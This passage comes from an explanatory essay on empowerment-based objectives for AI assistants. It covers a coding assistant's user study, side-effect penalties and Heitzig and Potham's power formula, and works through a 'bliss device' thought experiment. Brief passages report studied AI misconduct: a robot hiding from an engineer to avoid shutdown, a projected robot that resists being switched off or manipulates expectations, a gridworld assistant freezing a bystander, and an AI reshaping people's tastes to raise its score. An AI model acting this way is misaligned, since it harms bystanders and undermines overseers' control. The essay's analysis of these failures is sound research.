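Now suppose the assistant serves many people, a quarter of whom prefer each of the four destinations, and it cannot tell who wants what. Opening the fourth way spreads their choices over four places instead of three, which raises the score from 1.6 to 2 bits. The measure works well when the assistant faces every possible goal equally often. According to Myers and colleagues, under other assumptions about what people want, it would need a correction that favours the states people are more likely to value. To make that correction, a designer would need some of the knowledge of human goals that the method was meant to avoid needing.

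Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give another example of information without success, in which an assistant rewires a person's controls so that every goal leads to the wrong outcome. Her actions can still carry just as much information, but she never gets what she wants. Myers and colleagues' theorem avoids this problem because it assumes that the person responds sensibly to whatever the assistant does, so she would learn the new wiring. Real people might take a long time to work it out.

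### A coding assistant that knows when to stop

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied effective empowerment to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. The state is the program so far, and the programmer's action is the next token she writes, a token being a word or part of one. The information that this token gives about the later text can't exceed the uncertainty about the token itself:

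*I*(next token; later text) ≤ *H*(next token).

They estimate that uncertainty from a single example, using the probability *p* that a language model assigned to the token that actually came next. The estimate is −log₂ *p*. A closing bracket with a probability of 0.95 scores 0.07 bits, and a token with a probability of 1/16 scores 4 bits.

Writing predictable text therefore would not empower the programmer, so the assistant should write it for her. To train the assistant, Ellis and colleagues cut a finished program at a random point and multiply the probabilities of the tokens that follow. They keep the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold, and train the assistant to write that much and stop. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.97, 0.9 and 0.4, the running products are 0.95, 0.92, 0.83 and 0.33. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns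 to suggest the first three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

In practice, the assistant finishes lines and writes routine code, then stops where the program could continue in several ways. But the method measures how predictable a choice is, not how much it matters. A variable's name may be as hard to predict as the choice of an algorithm, even though the name doesn't change how the program runs. And if most programs in the training data leave out a safety check, the assistant may learn to leave it out too, without letting the programmer decide.

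The method is meant to learn from text written by people, but in these experiments it learned from a language model's solutions to 4,138 competition problems.

Ellis and colleagues first tested the assistants with another language model as the programmer. On 554 problems, this simulated programmer solved 17.6 per cent with the empowerment-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and 7.0 per cent with the best alternative assistant built on the same model. With a different model as the programmer, the figures were 28.2 and 17.0 per cent. They did not report results for the simulated programmers without an assistant. The 2025 abstract of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* gives an average improvement of 192 per cent over one type of baseline, but in the tables only the Llama assistant shows an improvement close to that size. The later abstract, on the website of the 2026 ICML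 machine-learning conference, omits the figure.

### Eighteen programmers

Ellis and colleagues then recruited 18 people. Each spent 25 minutes on one of two short programming problems without help, then worked on the same problem for up to 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant was the empowerment-trained Llama model, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20-token suggestions. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which.

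Of the 18 participants, 14 (78 per cent) said they would most enjoy using the empowerment-trained assistant. If people had no preference, a result at least this favourable would happen about 1.5 per cent of the time (the reported *p*-value is 0.015). A two-sided test, which also counts equally strong preferences for the other assistant, gives about 3 per cent. Sixty-one per cent said the empowerment-trained assistant's suggestions were more relevant, which could easily be chance.

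Participants accepted 8.08 per cent of the trained assistant's suggestions and 6.18 per cent of the other assistant's, which is the 31 per cent higher acceptance rate given in the abstract. But the trained assistant made about 208 suggestions per person and the other about 333, so people accepted fewer suggestions from the trained assistant in total (roughly 17 against 21). They also deleted fewer characters per accepted suggestion from the trained assistant (9.6 against 12.9), but its suggestions were only about half as long, so there was less to delete.

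People seem to have liked an assistant that interrupted them less. We can't tell from the study whether they liked it because it left the important decisions to them, since they might have equally liked a model trained in some other way to make fewer and shorter suggestions. Ellis and colleagues also didn't report whether participants solved the problem faster or more often with it. In the simulations, acceptance rates were a poor predictor of success. One simulated programmer accepted 54 per cent of suggestions from an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens and only 32 per cent from the empowerment-trained one, but solved more problems with the trained one. The main result of the human study is about enjoyment, which is a more direct measure of satisfaction than of what people were able to do.

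### Help that lasts

The assistants in these four studies could move blocks, fire thrusters, carry ingredients or suggest code. None of them could stimulate a person's brain or offer anything like the bliss device, so the experiments did not test whether an assistant trained this way would avoid wireheading someone if it could. Only Du and colleagues and Ellis and colleagues tested their assistants with people, and neither group tracked the participants' wellbeing over the longer term.

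Longer studies might reach different conclusions about what empowers people. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) compared language models with human helpers in a teaching setting. The models stepped in earlier and more often, and gave away much more of the solution. The paper mentions Ellis and colleagues' method as a possible remedy, but describes the balance between immediate help and later success as an open problem. Its students were mostly simulated, so it couldn't measure how much real people would have learned. A coding assistant that writes only the predictable parts would leave an experienced programmer free to make the difficult decisions, but a beginner who hasn't yet learned to write those parts might need the practice.

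## Counting the goals people can reach, and sharing power among them

An assistant trained on effective empowerment may keep Mara away from her sister, because her actions carry less information once she can go where she most wants to go. Heitzig and Potham avoid this by measuring, for each goal she might have, how likely she would be to reach it if she had it. With the library, the park and the pool open, she could reach any of three goals. Opening the way to her sister makes it four, whichever she prefers. Heitzig and Potham (2026) revised the theory behind this measure in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They credit Sen's capability approach with the idea but weight every goal equally, whereas Sen thought it mattered which things people could do.

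### From broken vases to human power

The mathematics comes from research on preventing robots from doing needless damage. A robot told to cross a room quickly may knock over a vase if its instructions don't mention the vase. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) wanted a penalty that would cover such damage without a list of fragile objects.

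One candidate is a penalty for making it impossible to return to the starting point. But once the robot has broken one vase, it can't return anyway, so breaking a hundred would add nothing to the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues instead consider every possible state of the world and average how much harder the robot has made it to reach each one. They call this relative reachability. Three vases, each whole or broken, give eight possible states, and the robot can reach all eight while every vase is whole. Breaking one vase puts four states permanently out of reach, a loss of 4/8, and breaking all three puts seven out of reach, a loss of 7/8.

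The penalty also depends on what the robot compares its effects with. In one test, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. A robot penalized for any departure from the starting state took the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi would have been irreversible. Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, which gives the robot no incentive to stop the person from eating.

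Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, moved from states to goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the robot some extra goals and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

penalty = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(action) − *Q*ᵢ(doing nothing)|.

Here *Q*ᵢ is how well the robot could do at extra goal *i* from then on. Relative reachability is roughly the special case with one extra goal for each state, except that it penalises only losses. The extra goals can be unrelated to what the designers care about. Five randomly generated goals could be enough to prevent damage such as pushing a crate into a corner where nobody can get it out, because a stuck crate interferes with many different goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on the method by adjusting the size of the penalty while the system runs, to limit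 how often bad outcomes occur in the long run.

Both penalties concern what the robot can do, not what people can do. Turner and colleagues penalise gains in the robot's abilities as well as losses, because a robot that hid from an engineer about to switch it off would keep abilities it would otherwise lose. Gains in people's abilities are usually welcome, and an assistant penalised for any change in what Mara could do would refuse to teach her to drive. Heitzig and Potham therefore measure people's ability to reach goals and reward the robot for increasing it.

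### Power as an effective number of goals

Calculating a person's goal-attainment power takes four steps:

1. List the goals she might have. A goal is a set of states of the world in which it counts as achieved.
2. For each goal *g*, estimate the probability that she would reach it if she had it, and reduce it by a discount for every step of delay. Call the result *C*(*g*).
3. Raise each *C*(*g*) to a power *ζ* (zeta) greater than 1, and add up the results.
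4. Take the logarithm to base 2.

As a formula, her power in bits is

*I* = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)^*ζ*.

If the discount is 10 per cent a step, a goal she is sure to reach in ten steps has a *C*(*g*) of about 0.35. The examples below ignore delay and set *ζ* to 2, the value Heitzig and Potham favour.

If Mara can choose between two sure outcomes, the sum is 1² + 1² = 2, and her power is 1 bit. Now suppose that she can only choose which of two coins to toss, and that all four possible results are different. Whichever result she wants, she gets it half the time, so the sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1 and her power is 0 bits. Klyubin and colleagues' empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, because the result always shows which coin she tossed. Goal-attainment power would also be 1 bit in both cases if *ζ* were 1. A higher *ζ* makes reliability count for more. (These sums leave out Mara's present situation. The full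 theory counts it as one more goal, already achieved, which keeps power from falling below zero.)

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from a set of axioms. One requires that the bits add up when a person's life has two independent parts. For example, if she has four possible jobs and eight possible homes, she has 32 combinations, or 2 + 3 = 5 bits. This axiom is why the formula uses a logarithm. They argue for *ζ* = 2 by imagining that one of *k* outcomes will happen at random whatever the person does. Her score is then −log₂ *k*, the negative of the log₂ *k* she would have with full control. This symmetry isn't evidence of how much people value reliability.

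Under another axiom, a person's power increases when probability shifts from a goal she is less likely to reach to one she is more likely to reach. This can have harsh results. Suppose Mara would have a 70 per cent chance of regaining her health if she tried, and a 70 per cent chance of finishing a degree. The formula squares each probability and adds the results, giving 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98. A robot that made her recovery certain and the degree impossible would raise the total to 1. Nussbaum would object that Mara has a claim to both health and education, but the formula sets no minimum for either.

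Unlike the vase penalties, *C*(*g*) depends on what a real person would manage to do, so the robot needs a model of how people pursue goals, including their mistakes, habits and beliefs. An unlocked door adds nothing to Mara's power if she thinks it is locked, so the robot has a reason to tell her it is open.

The robot also has a reason to make its behaviour predictable. Suppose it can do one of two tasks for her, A or B, and doesn't know which she wants. If it simply does A, she can get only A, and her power is 0 bits. If it offers two labelled buttons and commits to obeying them, she can get either, and her power is 1 bit. If the buttons were unlabelled, she would have to guess and would get what she wanted half the time. The sum would then be 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2 and the simplified score −1 bit, which is lower than if the robot had simply done A.

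### Which goals go on the list

If the list has one goal for each of Mara's eight ordinary outcomes and one for bliss, she can reach only the bliss goal in the locked bliss device, so her power is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. But the 2026 theory allows goals to overlap, so the list could instead have eight goals that the device satisfies all at once, such as feeling loved, being free of pain and having a full stomach. Mara would then score log₂ 8 = 3 bits, the same as on an ordinary day, although she controls nothing in the device.

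A designer could prevent this by choosing goals that exclude one another, so that each possible future achieves exactly one, as Heitzig and Potham suggested in 2025. Even then, the score depends on how finely the list divides the possibilities, as with the red and blue buses.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals come in many more variations than others, and that this could distort the measure. As one remedy, they consider making every possible state a goal, so that nobody has to write a separate list. Designers would still have to decide which differences between states the robot's model of the world should include.

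### How long a menu should be

Counting options always favours a longer menu, and so does empowerment, as long as each option has a different result. People make mistakes, however, and a longer menu gives them more opportunities to pick something they didn't want. Heitzig and Potham work out the best length for a person who wants exactly one of *k* options, all of them reliable. In their model, the probability that she picks the right one is

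*p* = *e*^*β* / (*e*^*β* + *k* − 1),

where *β* measures how accurately she chooses. If *β* is 0, she picks at random.

Since any of the *k* options might be the one she wants, her power is log₂(*k* × *p*^*ζ*). Lengthening the menu raises *k* but lowers *p*. Setting the derivative with respect to *k* to zero gives 1/*k* = *ζ*/(*e*^*β* + *k* − 1), and therefore

*k* = (*e*^*β* − 1)/(*ζ* − 1).

With *β* = 3 and *ζ* = 2, the best menu has about 19 options.

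| Options | Chance of picking the right one | Goal-attainment power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 bits | 1.00 bits |
| 8 | 74% | 2.14 bits | 3.00 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits | 4.25 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits | 6.64 bits |

Empowerment keeps rising as options are added, because mistakes in choosing an action don't reduce it. A robot that maximised empowerment would offer Mara a hundred options even if she then chose the wrong one five times out of six.

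Nineteen options may still be too many. Going from eight to nineteen adds only about a quarter of a bit, and Mara then gets the wrong thing almost half the time. If she were choosing a medical treatment, she would surely prefer the shorter menu. A higher *ζ* would make the best menu shorter. With *ζ* = 3, it has about 10 options, and she would choose correctly about 69 per cent of the time.

The best menu size also depends heavily on *β*, which the robot has to estimate. If *β* were 2 instead of 3, the best menu would have about 6 options, and if it were 4, about 54. The model assumes that every wrong option is equally tempting. In a well-organised library catalogue, people can choose among thousands of books without picking one at random, so a robot could often help more by sorting the options than by removing them.

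### Adding up power across people

An AI that serves many people needs a rule for comparing one person's gain with another's loss. Adding up everyone's bits would let it strip some people of all choice as long as others gained more. Heitzig and Potham therefore combine individual scores like this:

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−*I*),

where the sum is over people and *I* is each person's power. The term 2^(−*I*) is 1 divided by the effective number of goals that the person can reach. Someone with 3 bits contributes 1/8 to the sum, and someone with 0 bits contributes 1. The minus sign in front means that a larger sum gives a lower score, so the people with the least power pull the score down most.

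If two people have 3 bits of power each, the sum is 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4, and the score is 2. If one has 6 bits and the other has none, the total number of bits is the same, but the sum is 1/64 + 1, and the score is about −0.02. As long as the second person has no power, the score stays below 0, however much the first person gains.

When people have plenty of options, the formula allows a smaller gain for one person to justify a loss for another. Heitzig and Potham calculate that if two people each have a large number of options, taking one from the first can be justified by giving the second two more. If the second person already has twice as many options as the first, she must gain at least five to justify the same loss.

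In the general formula, the exponent is −*ξI*, where *ξ* (xi) sets the aversion to inequality. The examples above use *ξ* = 1. With this value, an AI cannot justify taking away someone's last two-way choice (reducing her from 1 bit to 0) by empowering one other person who already has at least 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham relate this protection to the idea that everyone has some minimal individual rights.

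But the protection can fail when more than one other person gains. Suppose three people have 1 bit each, so the sum is 3/2. If an AI takes away one person's last choice and raises the other two to 3 bits each, the sum falls to 1 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 5/4, which improves the score. Heitzig and Potham prove that the protection holds against gains to *k* others who start with 1 bit each if *k* is at most 2^*ξ* − 1. Protecting one person against gains to eight billion others would require a *ξ* of about 33, and the AI would then consider almost only the people with the least power. If the others start with more power, their gains count for less. With *ξ* = 1, at least five people who start with 3 bits each would have to gain to outweigh the loss of one person's last choice.

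Oddly, the formula can also give a larger population a lower score. Two people with 3 bits each score 2, but three such people score about 1.42. An AI that could influence how many people were born would therefore have a reason to prefer fewer. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of this kind, which also arise in theories of welfare, when AI systems operate on a very large scale, and they leave them unresolved.

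Similar formulas combine power over time and across uncertain futures, again giving extra weight to the worst moments. If two people must each have 1 bit of power on one of two days and 2 bits on the other, the AI should prefer that their 1-bit days fall on different days.

### Proofs and one experiment

These results are propositions about very simple situations, such as one person choosing from a menu. By similar reasoning, some of it informal, Heitzig and Potham expect such a robot to ask people to confirm their orders, to withhold some means of self-harm, and sometimes to manipulate people's expectations of one another or resist being shut down.

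The 2025 version includes one learning experiment. A simulated person stood behind a locked door in a small grid, and a robot earned rewards for increasing her power. Every open square counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. Franzmeyer and colleagues' helpers had already learned to open doors and keep out of the way using simpler measures, so this test doesn't show whether the new measure works better.

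Heitzig and Potham have promised a companion paper on larger environments. They also call for thorough, independent red-teaming, in which outsiders try to make the whole system fail. Among other dangers, they mention that errors in the robot's model of human behaviour could lead it to overestimate how much power people have.

### When an assistant serves only one person

Most assistants work for a particular user, and their designers may not consider how they affect anyone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Claire Yang and colleagues tested what this does to a bystander. They generated 400 layouts on a five-by-five grid, each with a simulated user, a simulated bystander and some boxes that block the way. The user and the bystander each walked towards a goal and got a new one whenever they reached it.

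Yang and colleagues trained one assistant to increase the user's effective empowerment and another to help her reach the goal it inferred she had. They varied what the assistants could do and used 100 layouts for each level of ability. The table shows how often the bystander had less effective empowerment than when the assistant acted at random.

| What the assistant could do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's inferred goal |
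|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The differences between the two kinds of training could easily be due to chance in the first two rows, but not in the last two.

In the last condition, the assistant could stop the bystander from moving for three steps at a time. The goal-inferring assistant did this repeatedly when the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the bystander's movements added noise that made it harder to get the user to her goal, and that freezing the bystander removed it. The other assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander, because its estimate of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random. If this explanation is right, the figure of 27 per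 cent is low more because of a detail of the calculation than because the assistant protects bystanders. A different model of the bystander might give a very different result.

The assistants also did harm in less obvious ways. Some that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the assistant left her there because freeing her would not help the user. Whether this counts as disempowering her depends on the comparison. She is worse off than she would be with an assistant that moves boxes at random, which would sometimes free her by accident, but no worse off than with one that does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues prefer the second comparison, which would not count this as harm.

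The percentages don't measure how often real assistants would harm bystanders. Yang and colleagues' program placed boxes around the user at the start so that she needed help, and the grid was so small that people easily got in each other's way. The simulated bystander also kept following the same kind of plan, whereas a real one might complain or go elsewhere.

A natural remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 other layouts, in which people had to pick up a key before entering the goal. The assistant trained only on the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Rewarding the sum increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also reached her goals more often, but the user reached hers significantly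 less often.

The joint objective gave both people equal weight, and Yang and colleagues say there is no objectively correct weighting. A plain sum also gives the same score whether one person has 6 bits and the other has 0, or each has 3. Heitzig and Potham's formula would score the equal split higher, but Yang and colleagues did not test such a formula, so we don't know how much more the user would lose under it. Either formula would require the assistant to know what each bystander can do, which may be unrealistic in a crowded street.

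## When options remain but the wish to use them is gone

In the unlocked bliss device, one of Mara's eight actions keeps her in bliss and the other seven still lead out, but she has lost the wish to leave. Some of the measures described so far give this version the maximum score, and others score it almost as low as the locked one.

### Scoring the unlocked device

The figures below are illustrations, because we have to invent how often Mara leaves.

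She nearly always acts the same way, but this doesn't affect her empowerment, which is still log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

Effective empowerment depends on what she really does. Suppose she stays on any given day with probability 0.99 and divides the remaining 0.01 equally among the seven exits. Each action has one sure outcome, so the mutual information equals an observer's uncertainty about her action:

−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂(0.01/7) ≈ 0.11 bits.

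The drop in Mara's score from 3 bits to 0.11 seems right, but a pianist who plays on 99 evenings out of 100 because she loves it, and spends the other evening on one of seven other things, would also score 0.11 bits. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* presents the score's dependence on what people choose as an advantage, since the aim is to help them reach the states they want and not every possible state. That is sensible for the pianist, but it also means that an assistant trained on this measure has as much reason to disturb her evenings as to get Mara out of the device.

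Mara's goal-attainment power depends on what we think the device did. If it changed her goals, Heitzig and Potham's definition still requires us to suppose, for each goal in turn, that she had it. If she wanted to see her sister, for example, she would walk out and see her. All eight probabilities of success are therefore 1, and her power is 3 bits.

Their sample model of human behaviour also has room for habit. With some probability, a person follows a default routine, and otherwise she pursues her goal, though not perfectly. Suppose the device gave Mara a habit of staying that overrides her goals 90 per cent of the time. She is sure of bliss, and she would reach each of the other seven goals with probability 0.1. With *ζ* = 2, her power is

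log₂(1² + 7 × 0.1²) = log₂ 1.07 ≈ 0.10 bits.

This calculation assumes she tries only once. The full formula assumes she can try again every day and discounts for the delay. Her power is then about 2.8 bits with a discount of 1 per cent a day and about 1.4 bits with 10 per cent, because she will probably beat the habit within a few weeks. But this treats each day's attempt as independent, and whatever stops her on Monday is likely to stop her on Tuesday too. If there is a 90 per cent chance that she never beats the habit, waiting doesn't help and her power stays at about 0.10 bits.

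An AI could not learn which model is right by watching Mara for longer. Suppose her goals are still spread evenly over all eight outcomes, but the habit overrides them about 98.9 per cent of the time. She then stays on 99 days out of 100 and uses each exit equally often, exactly as she would if the device had changed her goals and left her in full control of her actions. For a single attempt, her power is about 0.001 bits if the habit is overriding her goals and 3 bits if the device has changed them. Heitzig and Potham avoid guessing people's actual goals partly because behaviour does not identify them. The AI faces the same difficulty when it has to decide how much of her behaviour is habit.

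In the 2025 version of their theory, Heitzig and Potham list the share of habit as one of the settings most open to "wishful thinking", by which they mean a convenient but inaccurate model. In Mara's case, the convenient model is the one in which her goals have changed. An AI that adopted it would find nothing wrong with her life, but an AI that attributed her staying down to habit could raise her power by almost 3 bits by undoing what the device did.

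Learning what she wants could make matters worse. As a middle way, Heitzig and Potham suggest weighting the possible goals by how likely she is to have each, an estimate the AI would keep updating. Before the device, with equal weights, locking all seven exits would take away 3 bits. Once the device had made her want bliss 99 per cent of the time and the AI had learned this, locking them would take away only about 0.01 bits, so the AI would have little reason to protect them.

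### "She could leave if she tried"

Philosophers have long argued about what it means to say that someone *can* do something. According to the conditional analysis, a person can do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to David Hume, who thought that everyone who is not "a prisoner and in chains" has this kind of liberty. On Hume's view, Mara is a prisoner in the locked device and free in the unlocked one.

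The capability approach relies on the same condition, as does the score of 3 bits for changed goals. *The Capability Approach* (Robeyns and Byskov, 2025) describes capabilities as what people can achieve "if they so choose".

In 1968 the philosopher Keith Lehrer published a counterexample that many took to be fatal. He imagined being offered a bowl of small, round, red sugar balls when he has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. It may well be true that he would have taken one if he had chosen to, but he can't bring himself to choose it, so he can't touch one. The conditional is therefore true even though he lacks the ability. According to the encyclopedia, the case shows that psychological shortcomings can take away an ability just as external obstacles can.

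Mara may be in the same position. If she tried to leave, she would succeed, but perhaps she can no longer try. *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle, 2023) starts from J. L. Austin's distinction between having an ability, having an opportunity, and having both, which Austin called being able to do a thing "actually fully". In one of Kittle's examples, an excellent swimmer tied to a chair while a child drowns has the ability but not the opportunity. Mara seems to have both, since she can walk and the door is open, but she may still lack something she needs in order to leave.

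One reply is to separate psychological from non-psychological ability and say that the conditional analysis is right about the non-psychological kind. Empowerment would then be a good measure of what Mara's circumstances allow her to do, and a designer would need a separate measure of what she can bring herself to do. The encyclopedia's objection is that the ordinary notion of ability includes both. That objection hardly matters for a welfare target, provided the designer adds the second measure.

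The same case is a problem for more sophisticated versions of the analysis. Donald Davidson replaced trying with having beliefs and desires that would make the action reasonable, but the man with the aversion cannot have the desire. Mandelkern and colleagues (2017) say that a person can do something if she would do it by trying some action that is "practically available" to her. They don't explain why picking up a red sweet is available to most people but not to him. Romy Jaster (2020) holds that someone has an ability if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which she intends to.

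Jaster's account is close to Heitzig and Potham's probability of reaching a goal, and both can explain why a good golfer who misses an easy putt was still able to make it. She tried and failed, so the simple analysis implies that she could not have made the putt, but a success rate counts her as able because she makes most such putts. Neither account helps with the sweets, because both consider only cases in which the person already has the intention. Adding a habit to the model helps only if somebody has already decided that the aversion, or the device, is an obstacle to the person's will rather than part of it.

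Roderick Chisholm, who raised much the same objection as Lehrer, proposed an extra condition. As Kittle reports it, an outcome is in someone's power only if the conditional is true and nothing at the time is causally sufficient for her not to try. This gives odd results. If Mara leaves on one day in a hundred by pure chance, nothing guarantees that she won't try, so leaving is in her power. And if every event has a sufficient cause, nobody ever has the power to do anything she doesn't try to do, so the pianist is no freer than Mara.

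### When an AI settles her tastes

Kreps's model seems to avoid these puzzles, because it values Mara's options for what she may want later, whatever she wants now. But it values them this way only while her later wishes are uncertain.

In the earlier example, Mara might want either quiet or company on Saturday, and the library and her sister's house were together worth 8 to her. Either alone was worth 5, so her sister's house added 3 to the menu. Now suppose an AI makes sure she will always want quiet. The menu is still worth 8, but the library alone is now worth 8 too, so the AI could close off her sister's house without lowering the score.

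Giving her a fixed taste could even raise the score. The trip to the city was worth only 7 while her tastes were uncertain, but it is worth 10 to a person who always wants quiet, because she can go to the museum. An AI that can choose both her options and her tastes will look for the tastes that are easiest to satisfy, such as a settled taste for bliss.

Kreps's theory works for the case he described, in which a person chooses menus for herself. If she is certain of her tastes, she doesn't need spare options. A woman who has been happily married for forty years, for example, loses little when her former suitors marry. The problem arises when whoever scores the menu can also make her certain of her tastes. A designer could require the AI to keep scoring Mara's options by the tastes she would probably have had without its influence. Her sister's house would then still be worth 3, even if the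 AI had given her a strong preference for quiet.

### Craving and contentment

The device could remove Mara's wish to leave in two ways. Her craving for it might outweigh every other wish, or she might be quietly content and want nothing else.

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge's distinction between "wanting" and "liking" helps to separate these. In a 1991 experiment, he and Elliot Valenstein electrically stimulated the hypothalamus of rats, which made them want food more and eat eagerly. But the rats didn't like it more. When they tasted sugar, their faces showed no more signs of pleasure than before, and if anything more signs of disgust. Berridge and other colleagues also destroyed nearly all the dopamine in rats' brains. Those rats could still like food, since they licked their lips at a sweet taste, but they no longer wanted it. They stopped eating and would have starved if nobody had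 fed them.

Most people imagine a wirehead as someone who craves stimulation. A few reports describe this craving in patients. In 1986 the neurologist Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman who had an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain. It also gave her erotic sensations, and she began stimulating herself all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. She developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she begged her family to keep the stimulator away from her, but each time she soon demanded it back.

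Her begging is the most useful detail in the report because it shows that she wanted fewer options, which people never do in Kreps's model. It suggests that she still had other goals and something kept overriding them. A model in which habit drives a large share of her choices describes her well and gives her a low score, which most people would accept. An AI could look for the same sign in Mara by offering to make the device harder to use and seeing whether she agrees.

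But Mara, by stipulation, truthfully says that she is where she wants to be, so she would have no reason to ask for a lock. Her case looks more like that of the rats without dopamine, except that she still wants the one thing she has. No goal of hers is being overridden, so the model with changed goals seems to fit her better than the model with habit, and under that model she scores 3 bits. The more completely the device removes her other wishes, the higher she scores. A designer who thinks she has still lost something has to change the measure.

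### Repairs, and whether they condemn ordinary love

People often lose wishes without anything having gone wrong. A new father stops wanting to go out every night, a nun no longer wants to marry, and a retired surgeon no longer wants to operate. Any repair to the measure has to count the device as harmful without also counting these changes as harmful. Otherwise, the measure would give an AI a reason to interfere with some of the best parts of people's lives.

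Counting Nussbaum's internal capabilities, the abilities a person has developed in herself, is one way to fix the problem if the device has damaged Mara's practical reason. An AI could test for this damage by giving her a reason to leave, such as the news that her sister is ill and needs her. If Mara understands the news and says that her sister matters to her, but still cannot take it into account when deciding what to do today, part of her ability to plan her life no longer works. The pianist would go if she got such news. The nun could explain why she stays and perhaps what would change her mind, and the surgeon can plan her garden as carefully as she once planned operations.

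So this repair doesn't treat most ordinary cases as damage. It has more trouble with the strongest forms of love. One of the examples of compulsion that Kittle takes from Mandelkern and colleagues, "I cannot not climb mountains", could describe either an addiction or a vocation. A father who could not even consider abandoning his daughter is not weighing reasons either, but few people would call this damage. The repair also fails to rule out a subtler device that would leave Mara's reasoning intact but give her a sincere conviction that pleasure is the only good. When she heard about her sister, she would explain her decision to stay as clearly as any hermit.

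We could instead count the ability to form new wishes. For each goal, we multiply the chance that a person would reach it if she wanted to by the chance that she comes to want it, then square the products and add them as before. If the pianist has an even chance of coming to want each of the seven other things, her score is log₂(1 + 7 × 0.5²) ≈ 1.46 bits. If Mara's chance of coming to want each exit is 1 in 100, her score is about 0.001 bits. This measure finally distinguishes the two women, whose behaviour was the same.

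But a nun whose faith is firm may also have only 1 chance in 100 of coming to want another life, and she would score as badly as Mara. An AI would therefore gain by weakening her faith, and more generally by making people fickle. A designer could instead count only the wishes that a person would form if she had good reason to. The nun would pass this test because she would want to leave if the convent caught fire. But somebody would still have to decide what counts as a good reason in less obvious cases, and counting options was supposed to avoid such judgements.

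Adding "wanting to leave" to the list of possible goals doesn't help either. The formula would then give the chance that Mara would acquire this wish if she wanted to acquire it. The man with the aversion may well want to be rid of it, and he could see a therapist, but Mara doesn't want to want to leave. If she did, she could have the device reversed, so the formula again gives her the highest score. Lehrer's objection to the "if" still applies, now to wanting the wish rather than to wanting to leave.

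The remaining repair is to judge a wish by what caused it, as Elster did with the fox who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour. Mara's contentment would then not count in the device's favour. But stated so broadly, the rule would discount nearly everything people care about, including love, which nobody decides to feel, and religious faith, which most believers got from their parents. It would also count against the surgeon, who may have started saying she never much liked operating when her hands began to shake. That is close to what the fox did, but it would be unkind to hold it against her.

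The rule works better if it covers only the AI's own influence, so that the AI gets no credit for any wish it caused or removed. This is the same remedy as scoring Kreps's menus by the tastes Mara would have had without the AI, and it needs no general theory of which wishes are authentic. Love, faith and retirement pass the rule as long as the AI didn't bring them about, while the device fails because the AI brought it about. The AI could still teach Mara the cello if she asked, but it would get no credit for her new love of the instrument.

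The longer Mara lives with an AI, the harder it becomes to say what she would have wanted without it, and after ten years any answer would be largely guesswork. The rule also protects her only from changes the AI causes. If depression or a stroke took away her wish to see anyone, an AI that followed this rule and otherwise counted her options would find all eight still open and conclude that nothing was wrong. To notice that she needed help, it would also have to look at her internal capabilities. The two repairs could be used together, with the rule about causes limiting what the AI may gain from changing people and the check on internal capabilities showing who has lost something. Neither would settle the case where Mara, while of sound mind, asked the AI to remove a wish and it did.

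## Whether people may choose permanent bliss

In the version of the bliss device in which Mara can choose permanent bliss, the AI has not changed her wishes. She has eight ordinary options and a ninth that gives her bliss for the rest of her life and ends all further choice. Suppose she fully understands this and decides to take the ninth option.

An AI that aims to protect her options cannot protect all of them. It must either forbid the device, which takes away an option because she wants to use it, or allow the device and let her lose all her later options in one step.

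### An option that stays open while nobody takes it

An AI that looked only at today would always offer the device. Nine sure outcomes are worth log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, and eight are worth 3, so the device adds 0.17 bits. Now suppose the AI adds up Mara's empowerment over all future periods, with a discount factor of 0.95, so that each period counts for 95 per cent as much as the one before. Without the device, her total is

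3 + 3 × 0.95 + 3 × 0.95² + … = 3/(1 − 0.95) = 60 bits.

Once she is in the device, she scores 0 for ever. Taking it therefore costs her everything after the current period, which is 0.95 × 60 = 57 bits. If *p* is the chance that she takes it in any one period, the AI gains by leaving it open only when

0.17 > *p* × 57,

that is, when *p* is below about 0.3 per cent.

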